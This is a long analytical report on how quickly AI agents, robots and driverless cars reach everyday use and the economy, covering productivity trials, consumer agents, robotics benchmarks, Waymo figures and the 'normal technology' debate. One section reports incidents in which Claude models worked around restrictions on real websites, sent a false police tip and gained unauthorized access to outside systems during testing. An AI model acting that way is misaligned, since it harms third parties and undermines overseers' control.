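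These percentages measure different things. Some tests give credit for part of a job, while the Remote Labor Index gives credit only if the whole result is as good as a professional's. That probably explains some of the gap between 68 percent and 16 percent, and the lower figure is closer to what a paying client would experience.

### The trial that programmers would not sit through

Agents have spread furthest in programming, and METR has twice tried to measure how much time AI saves there. In the 2025 trial, which involved 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown was real for that group, but its size was not measured precisely. The trial was also limited to tools from the first half of 2025.

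METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. Participants listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
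| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR thinks they probably understate AI's benefit, because the trial missed the people and tasks that would benefit most. More programmers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some programmers from joining.

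Agents also make it hard to say how long a task took. Suppose a programmer starts agents on three tasks, switches among them, and finishes all three in three hours. Without AI, each task would have taken two hours, for a total of six. If the programmer records three hours for each task, AI appears to have made each one take 50 percent longer, even though it doubled the programmer's output.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6 percent speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the programmer who gained most. This fits METR's explanation, because the tasks that programmers kept out of the experiment were mostly ones where they expected a big gain. But even 25 percent is far below the several-fold speed-ups that some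 programmers report.

People's refusal to take part may be the more telling result. It shows that by early 2026 many of them had reorganized their work around agents and didn't want to go back, even for a few paid hours. It doesn't show that AI makes them faster, since the programmers in the first trial had also believed that it did.

### Dots and Muse

Consumer agents are much newer. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI announced Dots later that month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent for everyone that suggests ideas and carries out requests. According to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), it can order groceries online or call customer service for the user. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) found after a few days of testing that the agent took very little learning.

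At first, a personal Dots account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, Keverenge notes. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman said the release was limited because the agents use a lot of computing power and because OpenAI wanted to learn how people would use them. On December 2, the company opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI said more efficient models had made this possible. So a release that seems only to lower costs can give many more people access to an agent, which is easy to miss when judging models by their abilities.

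Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 21, according to CNA. That is roughly one person in 40, a high share for a product six weeks old. But setting up an account takes a few minutes and requires no commitment, and Meta can promote Muse to its huge existing audience. The figure doesn't show how many people gave Muse a second task or still used it a month later. Zuckerberg also expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026), but that expectation isn't evidence of how much people use it.

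There is little evidence of what people actually delegate to agents. OpenAI suggests using Dots to hunt for apartments, rearrange volunteers' shifts and look for customers for a small business. These examples show where OpenAI thinks the demand is, but they aren't a record of what customers have done with the product. Most involve watching for something over days or weeks, which people do badly because they forget, and most leave the important decision to the user.

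In the United States, subscribers have to approve purchases that a Dot makes through ChatGPT's Wallet. This limits the damage from mistakes, but it also limits how much time the agent can save. Someone who approves a $20 delivery with a glance will probably reread everything before approving a $900 flight. If people begin to approve purchases without looking, the approval step will no longer protect them.

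### What delegation costs

An agent's work is free of effort only if nobody has to explain it, check it or repair it. The expected time is the time for explaining, plus the time for checking, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the time to redo the job. Take a job that a person could do in an hour and explain in five minutes, and suppose that checking always finds a failure:

| Agent's success rate | Time to check | Expected time for the person |
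|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 40% | 10 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 95% | 45 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 80% | 45 minutes | 62 minutes |

An agent that fails most of the time still saves a few minutes if its work is quick to check, while one that succeeds 80 percent of the time is worse than no agent if checking takes 45 minutes. It therefore makes sense for agents to start with tasks that are easy to check, even if they are only moderately good at them.

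An agent's work is hardest to check when something is missing. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. A client who checked every sentence of the answer would have found no mistake, but it left out that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through.

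Agents can also have drawbacks for people who don't use them. An agent that stores details of its user's life also stores details about friends and relatives who never agreed to it. Krištopaitytė (2026) raises this concern about Muse in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*.

Agents can also do things that nobody authorized. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, but Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described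 the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of the company's most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later judged such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for break-ins, but the milder overstepping in the October report happened during internal use as well as tests, so attack exercises can't fully explain it.

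The persistence behind these incidents is also part of what makes agents useful. An agent that stopped at every error message would finish very little, so developers want one that tries another way. But this persistence is harmful when the obstacle is a rule. We can't estimate how often this happens from a handful of reported cases, but an agent that acts thousands of times a day must overstep very rarely before people can leave it unsupervised.

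### Work that has moved beyond the chatbot

In programming, AI has clearly moved beyond the chatbot form. By February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was writing about 4 percent of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to METR. After heavy early use of GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space called it one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. The FrontierCode results suggest that maintainers would still reject many changes made by the best agents. But programmers can run tests, see exactly what changed and undo it, so they can delegate to an agent that is often wrong.

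The same has happened in mathematics where a computer can check the proof. Basic charts, routine data analysis and form filling are following, and office workers increasingly receive a finished draft from an agent rather than advice on how to write one, though someone still has to review the draft. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 close to human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

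Agents have changed freelance design, original research and tax advice much less, because their work can look professional and still contain errors that only a professional would notice. Their effect on household errands is harder to judge. Agents for these errands cost $20 a month or less, but a person who set one up in October to watch an internet bill may not have had a price rise yet.

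## Robots and driverless cars as a second way out

An agent can order a week's groceries, but somebody still has to carry them indoors, cook and wash up. For physical work like this, the breakout prediction depends on robots and driverless cars. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots still struggle in unstructured environments, while driverless cars already operate on a mass scale.

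### From camera images to movements

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", and outputs movement commands. For a robot arm, a command is typically seven numbers. Three move the hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. The arm moves slightly, the cameras take new pictures, and the model computes the next command.

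A separate controller turns these commands into forces at the joints. To keep a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human shape) upright, it must make hundreds or thousands of small corrections a second, as the blogger ameliakmichael explains.

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures, then train it on demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control, and training adjusts the model until its commands resemble the person's. This is much like next-word prediction, except that the model predicts movements instead of words. Developers can also let virtual robots practice in a simulation, where falls do no damage, or use reinforcement learning on a real robot.

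Broad training seems to help robots as it helped chatbots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that covered 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. On nearly every task, a broadly trained model then adapted to the task did at least as well as a model trained only for that task. But a robot still needs extra data for each hard task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies use its robot models over the internet and upload their own data to adapt them.

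### What a new chatbot model adds to a robot

Robot models often contain a small, fairly old language model. The one in a Physical Intelligence robot model has 3 billion weights, and the one in a model from the humanoid maker Figure has 7 billion. Once a robot can identify the cup on the table and understand the request, knowing more chemistry won't help it lift the cup. ameliakmichael argues that this is why new frontier models rarely lead directly to better robots.

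In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested what carries over from chat models to robotics. They had chat models with no robotics training control several robots, mostly in simulation, and varied how much of the work the model had to do itself.

| What the chat model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Steer an arm through kitchen tasks | 0 to 5.5% success |
| The same, with a pointer that reports what is where and how far away | Claude Mythos Preview rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks |
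| Make a collapsed humanoid stand up | No model did it once |
| Write a program that balances a four-legged robot | The best models lasted nearly two seconds, about as long as the test ran |
| Give directions to a four-legged robot that can already walk | Best score 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tests |

Chat models' skills at planning and recognizing objects carry over fairly well to robots, and newer models also learned more from failed attempts. But the models are too slow to control a legged robot directly. That takes about 83 commands a second, and they managed fewer than one every two seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while each model worked, but a real robot would have fallen over in that time. Longer reasoning, which has improved chatbots a lot, made little difference to most of the results.

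The researchers also let chat models supervise a robot model and override its commands. Every chat model made the robot model perform worse on familiar tasks, but the strongest ones sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that the robot model couldn't do at all. A frontier model may therefore be most useful to a robot when something unfamiliar happens.

In trials with a real four-legged robot, no model completed a full loop of the office corridors. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a small trash can and judged that it was out of the way, but then walked the robot into it and dragged the can for a couple of meters. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door.

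These tests did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. In September, the MIT researcher Isola wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that the old limits were "starting to melt away" with such models. Isola expects chat models to operate robots from the cloud as they now operate web browsers, which could make any connected robot more capable without new hardware. He concedes that these models are still slow and far worse than systems built for a particular robot.

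Frontier models could also help indirectly, by building more realistic simulations or learning how to move from ordinary videos. Ameliakmichael thinks this could make robotics improve much faster than its own trends suggest, but notes that coding agents have not yet dramatically affected the field. For now, a new chatbot model is weak evidence that better robots are coming soon.

### Scarce data and costly mistakes

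Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that there is 10,000 to 100,000 times less data for training robots than there is text online.

People collect much of this data by steering robots for hours. Videos of human work are plentiful, but they don't record the commands that would make a robot do the same thing. Simulations are cheap, but friction is hard to simulate, so a robot that has learned to grip a virtual glass may drop a real one. The forum post *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for handling objects are trained with only about 1 percent as much computing power as frontier models. Data is probably a tighter limit than computing power, so developers can't solve the problem just by buying more chips.

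Handling objects also requires more precision than moving around. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A driverless car also has to avoid touching anything but the road, whereas a robot's hand has to touch objects with the right amount of force.

How reliable a robot must be depends on where it works. Warehouse operators can keep people out of the robot's way and arrange everything around it. Homes differ and change every day, and a robot's mistake there can break something or hurt someone. Errors also compound over a long job, as they do for software agents, but a robot can't undo physical damage such as a broken plate.

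### Brooks's argument about hands

The best-known case against humanoid robots is *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025 by Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks argued that money spent on training humanoids would not give them skillful hands. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch, and Brooks puts the number of light-touch receptors in each hand at 17,000 (Fortune, 2025). Engineers had spent decades learning to record and process sound and images before AI learned to use them well. They have no comparable experience with touch, so Brooks thinks that training a robot mainly on what people's hands look like leaves out much of what makes those hands skillful.

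Brooks also thinks that robots won't get cheaper the way computers did. A chip can do the same calculation with ever smaller parts, but a robot that lifts a heavy box needs motors and limbs strong enough to lift it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as conceding that the size and price of machines might eventually fall by a factor of four. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot, because it might fall.

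He expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look neither like today's robots nor like people. But he thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had said six months earlier that the problem was a few years from a solution. Huang has a financial interest in the matter because Nvidia sells chips to robot makers. jacobrintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, was even more optimistic and thought robots could handle objects at human speed with 90 percent reliability by the end of 2026.

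Companies' closest reply to Brooks is what their robots have done. A Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door with a key, a task one roboticist called extremely hard without a sense of force. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims they match human speed with 99 percent reliability. The connectors hang from flexible cables, which are notoriously difficult for robots to handle. If CATL's figures are right and the robots pay for themselves, Brooks's ten-year estimate was far too long. However, Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded only about half the time across the set of tasks that included the key, and neither company showed that the skill transfers to other locks or connectors.

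Brooks seems right about the robots of 2025 but too confident about the next ten years. Cameras have made up for missing touch better than his argument suggests, but only on a few tasks. Robots have become as reliable as jacobrintamaki hoped in some warehouses and on some simple jobs, but not in homes.

### Robots at work

Rivière and Denain reviewed what robots could do by themselves in February 2026. They left out the large majority of industrial robots, which follow a script or a remote operator.

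| Task | State in February 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists; Amazon's robot arm works at close to human speed |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | Figure's humanoid was 95% accurate for an uncut hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Folding laundry | Works in the lab; commercial use for towels | Dyna Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients, 99% of them acceptably |
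| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Physical Intelligence's robot worked in new homes, but often needed several tries |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Separate parts only | No robot had done the whole job |
| Building IKEA furniture | Fragments only | A robot held planks in place while a person did the screwing |

Demonstration videos make robots look more capable than they are. Companies often speed them up, sometimes tenfold. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin, but this was in a training warehouse, and the robot hadn't removed the bag from an indoor bin or tied it. Another humanoid, 1X's $20,000 Neo, watered plants, but a person was apparently controlling it. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and says people had to take over remotely in many unusual situations.

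A newer test better shows how robots cope with unfamiliar homes. In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data beforehand. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and that Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

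A model with the same hardware and task training, but without Figure's large dataset of human behavior, Index, scored only 9 percent, so more data of the right kind clearly helps. However, the robots had already trained on the same kinds of task, though not in those homes, and Figure ran the test itself. If the average applied to bed-making, a robot would fail about three mornings a week. Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot would need to be more than 90 percent reliable at laundry and cleaning to open up a large market.

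Sales of humanoid robots are a poor measure of how much work the robots do. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a Chinese industry official, of over 40,000 from China alone in the first half. The two figures probably don't count the same machines.

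Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the recent growth, according to the industry tracker HumanoidMegaHub. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Most of the others were for entertainment.

Investors are paying for what humanoids may do later. Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids for longer than most of its rivals, reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its main customer's site. In November, it listed on the stock market at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with an order from a related company for 1,000 robots to be delivered in 2027.

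### Driverless taxis in California

Driverless taxis are much further along. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts its new total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (mherger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. At first, only some of the people who had signed up could ride. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could hail a car in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio.

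The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed those for the third quarter:

| Measure | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rides in September | 1.53 million, or about 51,000 a day | Up 50% in a year |
| Rides in the quarter | 4.08 million | Down 3% from the previous quarter |
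| Miles driven | 33.3 million | Up 18% from the previous quarter |
| Miles without a passenger | 47.9% | Up from 41.1% |
| Collisions | 201, or 6.0 per million miles | Down from 291 |
| Stops with remote help | 4.9 per thousand miles | No change |

Waymo's collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. Collisions per ride also fell, by about 29 percent, so driving without passengers doesn't explain the improvement. These figures show that Waymo's cars are getting safer. They can't be used to measure how much safer the cars are than human drivers, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, while statistics on human drivers miss many minor bumps.

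Waymo's staff helped its cars remotely about once every 200 miles, or four times per hundred rides. This is still very different from controlling a robot throughout, because one employee can help many cars. But the rate of remote help didn't fall during the quarter, and unless it does, staffing will have to grow with the miles driven.

Waymo's rides fell in July and August, after it had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. A company that runs the same software in every car can improve them all at once, but it may also have to restrict the whole fleet.

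### Time horizons at the wheel

METR's 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* looked at whether time horizons grew as quickly outside METR's own software and research tasks. It covered science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and Tesla's driver-assistance system, among others.

METR estimated a time horizon for driving from Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars went before a person had to take over. If takeovers happen at a constant average rate, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), where k is the average gap in minutes. The time horizon is the drive length at which this chance falls to 50 percent. It equals k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car with an average gap of 100 minutes has a time horizon of about 69 minutes.

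| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | About as fast |
| Driving (Tesla) | | Doubled about every 20 months |

Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. Computer use started far behind but was improving quickly, and driving was improving much more slowly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could operate ordinary desktop software.

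METR called these estimates noisy. Tesla owners may use the system mainly on easy roads, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked the data to check. There doesn't seem to be a newer comparison across fields, but Waymo's remote-help figures allow a rough substitute. At METR's assumed city speed of 30 miles an hour, a stop for help every 204 miles means one about every 6.8 hours, which gives a horizon of 4.7 hours. This number isn't directly comparable with Tesla's, because a stop for remote help isn't the same as a driver taking the wheel.

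*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes robotics as a promising field for time-horizon measures, but says that human working time may not be the best way to rate robot tasks. A robot that can sort packages for an hour might fail to thread a needle, which takes a person seconds. The start-up Robocurve is trying to build standard tests of robots, and has released free software for running both robot models and chat models on them.

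### How long a fleet takes to grow

A developer can release a chatbot model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. A robot model can also reach every compatible robot quickly, and Physical Intelligence says it can rapidly update the models behind its service. But somebody has to build the robots first, and existing robots may not be able to use the new model. HumanoidMegaHub reports that a large new robot model from Amazon runs on 500 robots. Amazon has more than a million robotic machines, most with limited autonomy.

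The table shows how long makers would take to build a million humanoids, and then 65 million, enough for half of US households. It assumes that they produce 64,000 in the first year, four times Counterpoint's third-quarter figure, and that none wear out.

| Growth in yearly production | Time to 1 million robots | Time to 65 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 years | About 1,000 years |
| 50% a year | 5 years | 15 years |
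| Doubles every year | 4 years | 10 years |

If each robot lasted five years and production didn't grow, the fleet would never exceed 320,000. For production to double every year, factories would have to make about 33 million robots in the tenth year, roughly a third of the car industry's annual vehicle output. At $20,000 each, 65 million robots would cost $1.3 trillion. Shipments seem to have at least doubled in 2026, but from a very small base, and the robots were largely for entertainment.

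So physical systems probably won't follow the release cycle of language models for long, even if robot models start to improve as quickly. A software update could improve every robot in a fleet overnight, but the number of people with access to one would still depend on how fast companies could build factories, get permits and open repair shops, so a breakthrough in robot software in 2027 would change few homes that year.

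A driverless taxi can reach more people than a household robot because it serves many passengers a day instead of one home. Even so, 51,000 rides a day is about one for every 770 Californians. If rides keep growing by 50 percent a year, it will take nearly six years to reach one ride a day for every 77 Californians.

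## How new abilities reach daily life and the economy

Software can spread faster than robots or taxis because nobody has to build each copy in a factory. But people still have to find out what a new model is good for, and employers have to decide what to let it do. Some observers expect this to take a few years, and others expect decades.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will take decades to change society in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society by the same slow route as electricity and the internet, and they divide that route into four stages. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software and list what limits the speed of each.

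| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much it helps | Unreliability, and the last stretch of engineering |
| Early use | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Learning, habits and safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Economic statistics | Reorganization, laws and norms |

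A model can do very well at the first stage and still be far from a useful product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but practicing law involves different work from answering exam questions. Early use then reveals problems that tests missed. *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed commentary on the essay, repeats its example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

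Some improvements also take longer because developers have to learn from real use. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but driverless cars took about two decades because developers had to try each improvement on real roads.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan said in a 2026 talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that it takes decades and has hardly begun, even in programming. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and answering for the result. If agents made the coding ten times faster, the whole job would still take 70 percent of the old time (two-thirds plus a thirtieth). The same staff could produce 43 percent more software, a large gain but far less than tenfold. Agents now help with testing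 as well, so the share of the work they speed up may be more than a third.

All of this could be true even if models keep improving. Narayanan thinks AI is already capable enough to transform the economy, and that the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory. The essay therefore supports the small-steps prediction for the next few years, but not for the next few decades.

### How factories took to electricity

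Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) traces how electric motors spread through American manufacturing. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade motors still made up well under half a percent of factories' mechanical power. Their share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and passed 50 percent only in the 1920s.

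According to History News Network, old factories were designed around one huge steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the floors around it, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Many owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. Others used one motor for each group of machines, which often added equipment without changing how the factory worked.

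The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then place machines in the order the work required and redesign the building around that order. Reis's *We're in 1905* cites later research by Paul David and Gavin Wright that puts trend productivity growth at 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Over ten years, the slower rate raises productivity by 16 percent and the faster one by 64 percent.

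Part of this delay is arithmetic. When a technology's share of production doubles from 1 to 2 percent, only a hundredth of production has changed. A rise from 40 to 55 percent is proportionally smaller but changes fifteen times as much production. David shows that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it is used in more than half of production.

Reorganization also costs a firm money before it brings any gains. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes five of them off production for two years to redesign how everyone works. Output falls by about 5 percent while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls. This is the dip in Brynjolfsson's J-curve, and it can be worse if the redesign fails.

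Even finished improvements may not show up in the statistics. One of David's examples is airlines that began taking telephone bookings around the clock. This helped customers but didn't raise the airlines' measured output.

Computers went through a similar delay. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David found that many companies had bought personal computers but used them as terminals for their old mainframes, much as factory owners had attached electric motors to old shafts.

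But David warned against using the history of electricity to predict the path of computing, because the outcome depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make. He held this view even though, by one measure, computers had spread through American business equipment at 26.4 percent a year, almost the same rate as motors had once spread through factories (26.2 percent). There is also some evidence that the delays are getting shorter. The IMF (2025) noted in its magazine that computing raised productivity much faster than steam had at a similar stage.

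### Why AI could spread faster than motors did

Most people who want to try AI already own a phone that can reach it, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and a family in 1995 had to buy a computer. They may not need a large company's servers either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

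Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that access isn't the same as use. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. AI seems to spread so fast, they argue, because everyone gets access at once and has to decide whether to use it, even if most decide not to. Early internet users had years to get used to the idea while computers became cheaper.

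Falling prices are another reason to expect faster change. Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI ability falls 13-fold a year. In one extreme case, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of five to ten times a year. By comparison, electricity's real price fell by about 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920, the fastest fall in David's figures. At that rate, a 13-fold fall would have taken 24 years.

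The economist Jack Triplett had made a similar objection about computers, whose prices also fell much faster than electricity's. David answered that the pace of change depends mainly on how hard it is to alter everything around the new technology. This answer applies fairly well to AI in offices. By Todd's figures, an agent could do an hour's programming for about 30 cents in early 2026, compared with $30 for a person. A further tenfold price cut would save the employer only 27 cents, far less than paying somebody to check the work would cost.

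Lower prices matter more for uses that were previously too expensive to offer. OpenAI extended its Dots agents to cheaper subscriptions once it had more efficient models. A company can also afford to have a cheap agent attempt the same job twenty times. But customers don't necessarily spend less, because many move to the newest model or give agents longer jobs. Todd noted that the price of renting AI chips rose 30 percent in four months.

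Agents could also do some of the adapting themselves, unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign a factory. An agent can write the software that connects two incompatible databases. GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary desktop programs, so a company may not have to replace its old accounting system before it can use AI. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt to jobs, whereas people had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies.

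This would probably shorten the middle two stages more than the last. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard look at India* (2025) attributes many stalled projects to organizations adding AI to existing work without settling who is accountable for its mistakes. An agent can draft a policy on accountability, but managers, insurers and courts have to accept it. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by the delay are obvious.

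A new company has less to reorganize than an established one. If it builds around AI agents from the start and undercuts older rivals, it can change an industry even if most existing firms don't adapt. *Lab vs. Life* compares such companies to Uber, which disregarded taxi laws. This possibility is a serious challenge to a forecast that change will take decades, especially in lightly regulated businesses such as software and marketing. The challenge is weaker in hospitals, where a start-up needs the same licenses as everyone else.

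*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to comparing AI with electricity, arguing that earlier technologies helped people think or act, whereas AI imitates thinking and could eventually replace nearly all labor. Slow adoption would then reflect how institutions work rather than what AI can do. Yet the essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after 2035.

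Narayanan and Kapoor seem more likely to be wrong about what AI will be able to do. They predicted that it wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. When the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026, the professionals scored only 0.26 points per question higher, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025. Their prediction hasn't failed yet, but it no longer looks safe. They also say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

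### A billion users and a quarter of firms

The latest figures on use come from companies' own announcements and surveys. OpenAI publishes user numbers for ChatGPT, and Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes them for the Gemini app. The polling firm Gallup surveyed American employees about AI at work for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and the consultancy McKinsey asked companies about profits for *The state of AI in 2026*.

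| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | Over 800 million, October 2025 |
| Monthly Gemini app users (Alphabet) | Over 1 billion, October 2026 | 650 million, a year earlier |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53%, third quarter of 2026 | |
| US employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | 16%, third quarter of 2026 | |
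| US businesses that use AI (Census Bureau) | About 25%, reported in December 2026 | |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey) | 37%, August 2026 | No change |

Chatbots have spread fast, but a weekly user may ask only one question a week. Many people also use both products, so adding the two user numbers would count them twice.

Only about three in ten employees who use AI at work use it every day. Half of employees use AI, compared with a quarter of businesses. Both figures can be right because the Census Bureau counts a plumber with two assistants the same as a large bank, and some employees use AI without their employer's involvement. Fortune reported that more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI. This variation between industries is roughly what one would expect, since AI still suits some kinds of work much better than others.

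McKinsey's figure is the least encouraging for the breakout prediction, because the share of companies that could see any effect on profit didn't increase even as models improved and more people used them. But AI can have economic benefits that don't raise profit. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers as lower prices, so no firm's profit rises.

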